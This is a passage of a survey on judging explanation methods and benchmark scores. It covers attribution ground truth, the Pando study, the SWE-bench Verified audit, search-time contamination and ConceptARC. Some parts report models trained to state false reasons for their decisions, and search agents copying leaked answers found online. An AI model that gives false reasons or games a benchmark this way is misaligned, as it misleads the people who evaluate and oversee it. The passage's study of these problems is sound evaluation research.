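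Clark and colleagues require an important feature to be associated with the label, so they count any weight on b as an error. But a model that calculates a − b uses b, so changing b would change its output. A method that gives b some weight describes the model correctly, even though it misidentifies where the information in the data lies. The low scores may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about whether an explanation should describe the data or the model.

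A model can also solve a problem with only some of the correct pixels. In the first problem, it can look only at the top left corner and answer "L" whenever there is no T. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this and chose measures that penalise missing pixels less than wrongly marked ones. They also found that different types of network produced very different heatmaps for the same problem, and warned that this could undermine trust. But the networks may have used different pixels, in which case the heatmaps should differ.

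### When the model follows another rule

A model can learn a different rule from the one that produced its data, so that rule may be the wrong explanation of the model's decisions. Faber and colleagues made this objection in a 2021 paper on graph neural networks, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. These networks classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Researchers often plant a different pattern, or motif, in the graphs of each class and expect an explanation method to find it.

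*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three ways that checking explanations against a known motif can go wrong. First, the network may not use the motif. If graphs of one class contain motif A and those of the other motif B, a network can look only for B and answer "A" when B is absent, because a constant in its calculation (a bias term) favours that answer. An explanation method that fails to find motif A is then correct. Second, the motif may be so easy to find that a trivial procedure, such as marking the nearest nodes, scores well. Third, the network may have learned the task badly, so that a poor explanation reflects poor training. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that in some benchmarks, randomly chosen nodes or links can recover the expected answer.

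*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple version of the objection for tabular data. In its example, the label depends on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model can then predict the label accurately from C and D. An attribution method that correctly names C and D as the features the model used would score lower for not naming A and B.

Their remedy is a generator that creates well-separated clusters of points and makes all the features vary independently within each cluster, so that C and D contain no information about A and B there. For each cluster k, it randomly chooses a mask m<sub>k</sub> of zeros and ones, which determines which features affect the label, and a list of weights w<sub>k</sub>, which determines how much they affect it. Agarwal and colleagues state that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the known explanation.

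This closes off the most obvious alternative rules, but the guarantee depends on how accurate "accurate" is. Suppose the label is 1 when 5x<sub>1</sub> + 0.1x<sub>2</sub> is positive, and both features are independent and normally distributed around zero. A model that ignores x<sub>2</sub> gives a different answer with probability

$$\frac{\arctan(0.1/5)}{\pi} \approx 0.0064,$$

so it is right 99.4% of the time. The mask lists x<sub>2</sub> as relevant, and an attribution method that correctly gives it zero would lose marks.

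Independent features also make the data less realistic. Clark and colleagues included correlated features because real images have them and they cause attribution methods to fail. A method that does well on independent features may still do badly on photographs.

### Testing every possible input

If a dataset is small enough, researchers can remove the uncertainty about a model's answers by testing every possible input. The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* make this possible by using only twelve features, each true or false. Each dataset contains all 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 combinations once. A logical formula determines the labels, and a column lists the relevant features for each combination. A network that labels all 4,096 correctly gives the same answer as the formula on every possible input.

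In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) extended this approach. They generated ten random formulas for each number of variables from three to ten, trained a network on each until it was 100% accurate, and ran attribution methods on all 4,096 inputs. One family of formulas used only AND and OR, while the other also used NOT and XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true.

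As the correct answer they used the degree of responsibility,

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where k is the smallest number of other variables that one must change before changing this variable alters the result. In "false OR false", changing either variable is enough, so both have a responsibility of 1. In "true OR true", one must change the other variable first, so both have a responsibility of 1/2. In "true AND false", only the false variable is responsible. This measure handles the model that accepts either cue better than removal does, since it gives shape and grass 1/2 each instead of 0.

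The table shows how far each method's scores were from the correct ones for formulas with ten variables. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. Saliency is the gradient method, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs.

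| Method | AND and OR only | With NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input times gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

Even when calculated correctly, Shapley values do poorly because they measure something other than responsibility. For example, XOR is false (0) when both its variables are true. If both start false, the first to become true changes the result from 0 to 1, and the second changes it back. Each variable contributes 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so its Shapley value, the average, is 0. But changing either variable alone would flip the result, so both have a responsibility of 1.

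B-ReX, which ranked first, is the researchers' own method, and they designed it to approximate responsibility, the quantity used here as the correct answer. An older measure, which counts how often a method's top features exactly match the relevant ones, gave a different ranking in one test. On a formula that joins two XORs with AND, Saliency's top features matched 77.4% of the time, DeepLIFT's 73.4% and B-ReX's 63.8%.

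A full truth table also fixes a network's answers only for inputs that are completely true or false. Gradient methods depend on how the network behaves between those values, where the formula is undefined and two perfectly accurate networks can differ. The approach doesn't scale either, since thirty true-or-false features already have more than a billion combinations, and even a tiny photograph has far more.

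### Measuring what the model depends on

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues deal with the gap between the two rules differently. They distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model, and they evaluate attribution methods only against the second. They identify the features that influence the model by removing part of the input and measuring the change in output, as in the removal method at the start of this section. The reference explanation then describes the model even when the model follows the wrong rule or makes many mistakes.

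To keep such removals from producing unfamiliar inputs, the framework builds on FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset of computer-drawn birds with separate beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. The dataset's training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not unfamiliar to the model.

The researchers applied the idea to three kinds of data. They turned the birds into black and white silhouettes with 47 classes, and then turned each silhouette's outline into a series of up to 1,251 distances from its centre. For tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a label that is 1 when

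$$0.5\sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2} + 0.25\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{2} + 0.125\sin\frac{\pi x_3}{2} > 0.6.$$

The models' F1 scores were 0.89 on silhouettes, 0.63 on outlines and 0.98 on tables. The next table gives the average similarity between each method's scores and the reference, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME fits a simple model to the model's outputs on altered copies of an input, RISE uses random masks, LORE uses rules, and T-SHAP is a version of Shapley values for time series.

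| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (two versions) | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

Only the gradient came close to the reference, and it did so only on tables. Its success there owes much to the design. To "remove" a feature from a table, the researchers lowered it by one step of 0.01, and for such a small step

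$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

The reference is therefore nearly the same as the gradient. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compared each feature with a baseline of 0, so they measured something different and got lower scores.

The reference also has the weakness of any method that removes one part at a time. If a model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail alone, both parts get a reference score of 0, and a method that gives them equal credit is marked wrong. An investigator who uses this framework first has to decide whether she wants to know about small changes, complete removal, or combinations of parts.

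### Do a model's internals help predict its decisions?

A practical test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. This test doesn't require choosing a correct explanation. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 720 language models with known rules. The paper also controlled for a confounder in earlier work, which is that a tool that reads the model's internals may seem useful without adding anything if an investigator could have learned the rule just by asking the model.

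#### Training rules into language models

Each model makes yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or requests that may violate a safety policy. An input has ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. For each model, the researchers drew a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A tree of depth two might first check whether the colour is red and then, depending on the answer, whether the horsepower is above 150. The researchers then trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions, and kept only models that agreed with their tree on more than 95% of validation examples.

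A third of the models learned only to give decisions. Another third also learned to state the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low". The last third learned to state a false reason that named only irrelevant fields. There were 20 models for each combination of topic, tree depth and type of explanation.

The investigator was a pair of language models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 received a model's decisions on ten randomly chosen inputs, plus the output of at most one tool for the same inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. Accuracy was the share of those predictions that matched the model's actual decisions. It therefore doesn't matter for this measure if the model had learned a slightly different rule from the one in its tree.

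Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V any stated reason, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)},$$

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If a true stated reason already settles the decision, I is zero and no tool can help.

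#### What the tools added

Two of the tools, the gradient and relevance patching (RelP), are attribution methods. RelP passes relevance back through the network much as LRP does. The logit lens translates the network's intermediate states into words. Sparse autoencoders break those states down into features with short descriptions, and circuit tracing maps how such features affect one another. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three groups of models. The last column covers models without explanations and compares the fields in the investigator's rule with those in the tree.

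| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Correct fields, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
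| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| None, but assuming a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

When a model's explanation was true, reading it worked better than any internal tool. When the explanation was false or missing, the two attribution methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. Zhong and colleagues describe the other tools as staying within about one point of the result without a tool, but circuit tracing was 1.7 points worse for models without explanations and 2.3 points worse for models with true ones.

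The last row shows the result for a simple program that had no access to the model's internals and took a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions. For models with false explanations, it was only 0.2 points behind RelP. Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped nearly as much as the best internal tool, but an investigator of a real model would not know this.

RelP helped much more with finding the relevant fields than with predicting decisions. For models without explanations, it raised the F1 for fields by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. With one field in the tree, the investigator without a tool was already right 94.4% of the time. RelP raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% with two fields, but only from 57.2% to 60.8% with four. Always guessing a model's more common answer would do almost as well with four fields, since that answer makes up 50% to 60% of its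 decisions. A tree with four fields has 16 end points, so ten decisions leave at least six of them unobserved, and knowing the right fields isn't enough to predict the model's decisions there.

#### Why attribution helped

To see what the tools measured, the researchers analysed their scores for five fields in 80 of the car models. They calculated how much of the variation in scores was explained by which field was being scored, and how much more was explained by whether that field was in the model's tree. These shares were 3.4% and 55.5% for RelP, 5.3% and 19.0% for the gradient, and 46.8% and 2.3% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores mostly reflected that an input mentioned a field such as colour, whether or not that field affected the decision.

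They also had Claude Code, a programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. It tested 78 versions and improved on RelP by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, without finding a new source of useful information.

These are small models with simple rules and clearly labelled fields, and Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder. The investigator could not choose its ten inputs, however, which made the test harder than necessary in one respect. With eleven inputs of its own choosing, it could take one and change each of the ten fields in turn, which would show directly which of those changes alter the decision.

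## Judging the scores of language and reasoning models

Researchers who test image classifiers usually know which pictures the networks trained on. With most commercial language models, only the developers know what is in the training data, which may include much of the public web. A model that answers correctly may be following the intended rule or a shortcut, or it may have seen the test item, or a close copy, during training. Researchers call this last possibility contamination.

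The table shows which test items can separate the three explanations.

| How the model gets the answer | Published item | New item with the same cues | New item with the cue changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Right | Right | Right |
| Shortcut | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Memory of the published item | Right | Memory doesn't help | Memory doesn't help |

New test items can expose contamination, but they expose shortcuts only if their cues also differ from those in the old items. A model can also use different methods on different items, so a single score may reflect memorized answers, shortcuts and the ability being tested.

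### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model has to fix the problem without seeing the tests that will grade its code. It passes if the new code passes the tests that came with the original fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

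In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for flawed tests, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

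- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test required a function with the name "get_annotation", which the description never mentions.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked functions that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three.
- The other 7 tasks had various other problems.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which a strong model had often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them except by luck, a perfect programmer would score about 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

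OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the task, its solution, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that could only have come from training. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for one task from a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its solution when given only the task's ID number.

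These examples are strong evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized. It says models were more likely to solve tasks they had been trained on, but gives no figures for that either. The "edit_only" case is less clear than the others, since a programmer who knows Django well might remember the parameter from its release notes.

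The two problems make each other worse. When a test requires a detail missing from the description, a model that has memorized the original fix can beat a better programmer who has never seen it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit judged about 30% of the tasks broken. Agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

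Flawed tests can raise a model's score as well as lower it. By the lower count, 531 tasks were sound. A model that passes 80.3% passes about 587, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement.

### Search agents that find the answers

A model that can search the web may find a test item during the test, even if the item was not in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Deep research agents search repeatedly, read the pages they find and then write an answer. Most experiments used Tongyi Deep Research because it is open and records every search.

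The researchers distinguished three levels of leakage. At the first, the search results point to a site that hosts the benchmark or similar exam questions. At the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source. At the third, it opens a page with both the question and the answer. This happened for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many exam-preparation sites have copied, and for 1% to 8% of questions on the other five benchmarks.

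Agents used the answers they found. One found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and abandoned its own reasoning. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, the agent's provisional answer was right 7.7% of the time just before it read a leaked answer and 89.7% of the time just after. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because steps without a provisional answer counted as wrong.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage can raise scores by up to 4%, citing the medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark. The agent got 24.8% of these questions right overall and 20.8% of those for which no suspicious site came up, a difference of 4 points. But it saw the answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which can account for at most 2 of the 4 points. The rest could come from partial leaks or from differences between the two groups of questions.

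The effect on MedMCQA may be larger. The agent got about 95% of the 507 exposed questions right. Without web search, its accuracy on the whole benchmark was 72.5%. If it would have scored about the same on the exposed questions without searching, leaked answers account for roughly 5 of the 15 points that searching added. The true number could be higher, because the agent searches longer on hard questions and so has more chances to find their answers.

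Finding an answer doesn't always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It got 99 right with web search and 97 without, so finding answers online can explain very little of its score. The 97 right answers don't prove medical reasoning either, because MedQA has been public since 2021 and Gemini may have seen its questions in training.

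#### Blocking the leaks

A more direct way to measure the effect is to block the leaks and ask the same questions again. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Glasseek* with BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. Their filter blocks sites that host benchmarks, as well as searches that name the benchmark. Without the filter, 11.2% of runs by the agent Agents-A1 involved leaks. Blocking them lowered its accuracy on those questions from 91.6% to 46.5%, and its overall accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%. Four other agents lost 0.1 to 2.7 points. The filter may also block useful pages on the same sites, so some of the loss may not be due to leaked answers. The paper promotes the team's own agent, which gives them a reason to stress the weaknesses of others.

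Blocking web pages does not remove what a model learned in training. In the same study, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions with no access to the web or to files. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports up to 44.5% for the agents it tested. It also found that more than half of their searches began with the agent's own guess rather than a lead from an earlier page. Such an agent may use the web mainly to confirm an answer it has already guessed. The score therefore partly measures memory rather than skill at searching, though this need not be contamination, because a model can learn an obscure fact without having seen the question.

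The paper introduces new questions, on which every agent scored below 2% without tools. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. These questions may also be harder in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

### Asking models for their rules

An investigator can ask a language model to state the rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with visual puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* to see whether high scores came from using the rules the designers intended.

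The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a simpler variant of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. The study counts each test grid as a task, for a total of 480.

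The researchers tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the puzzles either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and had to return a rule in words and the finished grid. The team compared these answers with rules and grids from an earlier study in which people had seen the puzzles as images.

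The team then sorted the rules by hand into three categories. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the example pairs but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties using the digits that stand for their colours, and remove the first two. This fits the examples only because of how the digits happen to be assigned. The rule from o3, which was to remove all the smallest objects, doesn't fit.

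To check the sorting, four people independently classified 192 of the rules. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average.

#### Rules behind the correct grids

Given text input and no programming tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people. The table shows which rules accompanied the correct grids, in percent. "Python" means the model could also write and run programs.

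| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1 | 68.4 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| o3, text and Python | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text and Python | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text and Python | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| People, images | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

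Nearly a third of o3's correct grids in the first row came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. When the intended rule is also required, o3's four-point lead in correct grids disappears. Multiplying the first two columns shows that o3 gave both a correct grid and an intended rule on 52.7% of the tasks. People did so on 54.0% even if none of the 18.8% of human rules that the team could not classify were intended, and on 67.7% if all of them were.

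People might also have used the digits if they had seen them, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that a high score on the text version proves humanlike abstraction, and that they can refute it without a comparison that is fair to people.

#### Too high in text, too low in images

Accuracy measures only whether the grid is right, so it misses every case where a model states the intended rule but draws the wrong grid. The next table compares accuracy with the share of all 480 answers that stated an intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. All the models could use Python. The shares for text are derived from the study's published breakdown.

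| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the grids were given as text, the digits gave the models additional patterns to exploit, and accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule. Accuracy did not overstate this for Claude, because Claude often stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid, which roughly offset the cases where it produced a correct grid from an unintended rule.

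When given puzzles as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They frequently misjudged the size of a grid, put an object in slightly the wrong place or confused colours. Such errors appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Since a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong, a model can identify the intended rule and still get no credit.

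The required answer format lowered some scores too. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% on text, but 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids in other formats.

#### Did the models use the rules they stated?

A model could use one rule to produce a grid and state a different one. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the accompanying grid in 92% to 98% of the text answers and 94% to 97% of the image answers. A model that made up its rules afterwards without regard to its grids would match them much less often.

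But a match doesn't show which rule the model used if several rules produce the same grid. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest values and take the second smallest, which gave the same colour. Models can also learn to give false reasons, as Zhong and colleagues showed by training language models to name irrelevant fields.

The stated rules also vary from run to run. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of tasks. Inconsistent classification probably explains some of this variation, since the human judges disagreed on about 15% of rules. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves that puzzle, while the overall share of rules in each category is more reliable.

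A stronger check is to change the suspected cue. In a preliminary experiment, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which doesn't change any puzzle's intended rule. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its accuracy fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%.

The model clearly depended on the usual format, perhaps because it had trained on ARC puzzles in that format. The experiment doesn't show whether the model used the order of the digits or just found strings of symbols harder to read. Assigning the same ten digits to different colours would help separate these explanations, because it would change the numerical patterns but keep the familiar characters.

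The three models in the main study date from 2025, and companies have since released newer ones. The shares of unintended rules that Beger and colleagues measured may not apply to the newer models, but a higher score on the puzzles would not show that these models use the intended rules.

### Ten tests for every rule

ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle, so a rule that works by coincidence has a fair chance of passing them all. The benchmark has also been public since 2023. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts.

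The program combines three parts. A layout determines which objects appear and where, a selector picks some of them, and an action changes the selected ones. For example, a puzzle about inside and outside can combine a layout with a box and scattered dots, a selector for the dots inside the box, and an action that paints them green. Replacing the selector with one for objects above a reference object makes a puzzle about above and below. Each concept limits which parts the program may combine. Because each puzzle is a small program, it can produce any number of grid pairs.

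The team built ConceptARC-100 by generating 100 puzzles per concept, each with three examples and ten test grids. They reviewed all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected 6.2% of them because the rule was inconsistent or the examples did not determine it. An independent reader identified the intended concept in 96.75% of cases.

The best of eight open models, Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. If a model either knew a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or failed completely, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of puzzles. If every grid were a separate gamble with the same chance of success, it would do so in only

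$$0.6348^{10} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1%. The actual result lies between these extremes. Partial rules and shortcuts would produce it, but so would careless errors. A model that knows every rule and makes a mistake on 5% of grids gets all ten right only 60% of the time. The models did not explain their rules in this study, so it can't separate the two causes.

Unfair puzzles, if there are any, can't explain most of the failures, because between them the models solved all ten test grids in 68.88% of the puzzles.

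In another experiment, accuracy rose sharply with the number of examples. VARC, a small network with about 18 million parameters, trained only on the example pairs from these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58.3%, and its accuracy on single grids reached 77.4%. More examples rule out more of the wrong rules, as the counting argument predicts. Mondorf and colleagues note that with 24 examples VARC beat all the large models, but those models had only three examples and had not trained on the puzzles.

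#### What the models represent

Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models. They recorded a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the point where it had just read the third example. To reduce the influence of particular grids, they averaged this over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They then measured how well the states group puzzles by a given property, such as the action. If h<sub>i</sub> is the state for puzzle i and d is a measure of distance, they calculated

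$$P\big(d(h_i, h_j) < d(h_i, h_k)\big),$$

where puzzle j has the same action as puzzle i and puzzle k has a different one. A value of 50% means that the states contain no such grouping.

The early layers of Qwen3.5-27B grouped the puzzles mainly by layout. Grouping by action was strongest at layer 39, where it reached 73.4%, compared with 64.5% for the benchmark's concepts, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for the selector. For instance, two puzzles that move objects lay close together even if one was about order and the other about inside and outside.

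Puzzles with the same action might simply look alike, so the researchers repeated the calculation using only comparisons between puzzles with similar layouts, colours and numbers of changed cells. The result at layer 39 fell only to 71.6%. Those visible features alone gave about 60%.

The models seem to have formed general categories of operation, which they would not need if they had only memorised puzzles. But these are not the categories ConceptARC is supposed to test, so a score on "inside and outside" may partly measure skill at recolouring or moving objects. The researchers have not shown that the models use these categories to solve puzzles. They suggest testing this by shifting a model's internal state towards another category and checking whether its answer changes accordingly.

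### New versions of old questions

Researchers can also generate new versions of an existing question by turning it into a template with a formula for the answer, then filling in new values. A template might read: "A farmer has x cows, buys y more and sells z. How many does she have now?" The answer is x + y − z. GSM-Symbolic applied this method to school mathematics problems in 2024. A model that can solve the problem should do as well on the new versions as on the original, while one that has memorized only the original answer will fail.

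Even a small drop may hide a lot of memorising. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the original questions and has the ability to solve a share A<sub>new</sub> of any such questions. If the questions it remembers are no harder or easier than the rest, its accuracy on the originals is

$$A_{\text{old}} = m + (1-m)\,A_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}}{1 - A_{\text{new}}}.$$

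A model that scores 90% on the original questions and 80% on new versions of them could have memorised half of the originals. The drop is only 10 points because the model would have solved most of the memorised questions anyway.

The formula assumes that the new versions are exactly as hard as the originals. If the template swaps 3 cows for 3,847, a model may make more arithmetic mistakes even if it hadn't memorised the originals. Researchers can check this by generating some versions with numbers in the original range and others with larger ones. They also need to exclude versions that make no sense, such as one in which a farmer sells more cows than she owns.

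Generators for ARC puzzles have similar problems. According to Mondorf and colleagues, RE-ARC (2024) produces new grids for all 400 original training puzzles, but these may vary much more than the originals. BARC (2025) uses language models to write new puzzles, some of which appear to be wrong. ARC-GEN (2025) follows the original distribution more closely. ARC-TGI (2026) covers half of the training puzzles with generators that people have checked.

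The difference in scores between the two versions of ConceptARC is hard to interpret for the same reason. The large models averaged 54.39% on the public puzzles from 2023 and 31.18% on the new ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the answer in the old version is usually a simple bar, while in the new version it is coloured bars or stripes drawn over the existing grid. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets.

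The generator allows a better comparison because it can also express every original ConceptARC puzzle. Researchers could generate new grids for the old rules and compare a model's scores on the new and published grids. If the model did much worse on the new grids, even though they were no larger or more crowded, it had probably memorised the published ones. A model that had memorised the rules themselves would still do well on the new grids, so this comparison can't rule out every form of contamination.

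### Publishing a benchmark or hiding it

Outsiders can check a benchmark for flawed tests and cues only if its items are published, but published items can end up in training data or in an agent's search results. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tests and trying to justify them. If a company kept such a benchmark secret, it might misjudge models for years without anyone noticing.

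OpenAI recommends protecting published files with a password and adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. These measures work only if developers filter out files containing the string and nobody copies the questions without it. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring users to register for access and agree not to redistribute the questions. They also want agents to search a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web, and companies to publish the full record of an agent's searches. Copies are difficult to control after release. MedMCQA's questions, for example, are now on exam sites, forums and social media.

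Test creators can instead keep some items private. ARC started with 1,000 puzzles, of which its creator published 800. The 2024 ARC Prize competition used a private set of 100. But testing a commercial model through its public interface means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it, so the organisers used a separate "semi-private" set of 100 for an early version of o3. The model scored 88% at its highest setting. With only 100 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points in each direction.

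Private items protect against contamination but not against shortcuts, because items from the same source contain the same cues. A private set of ARC puzzles that codes colours as digits still lets a model exploit the digits. Outsiders can't check for this because they can't see the items.

New questions are another option, but they don't stay new. The LiveBrowseComp questions are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, where future models may train on them and search agents may find them. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, but this takes a lot of work.

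One compromise is to publish the program that generates the test items but keep the items themselves private until after the test. Anyone can read the code, generate practice items and look for cues or ambiguous rules. For each test, an independent body generates new items from a new secret random seed. It publishes the seed afterwards so that others can recreate the exact items and check the grading.

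This prevents a model from memorising the test items, but a developer could still train it on millions of items from the same program. The model might then learn the program's patterns, such as its limited set of layouts and actions, without improving at other puzzles. VARC's improvement with 24 examples shows how much such training can help even a small network. The organisers could also hold back a few layouts and actions, although outsiders then couldn't inspect those parts before the test.

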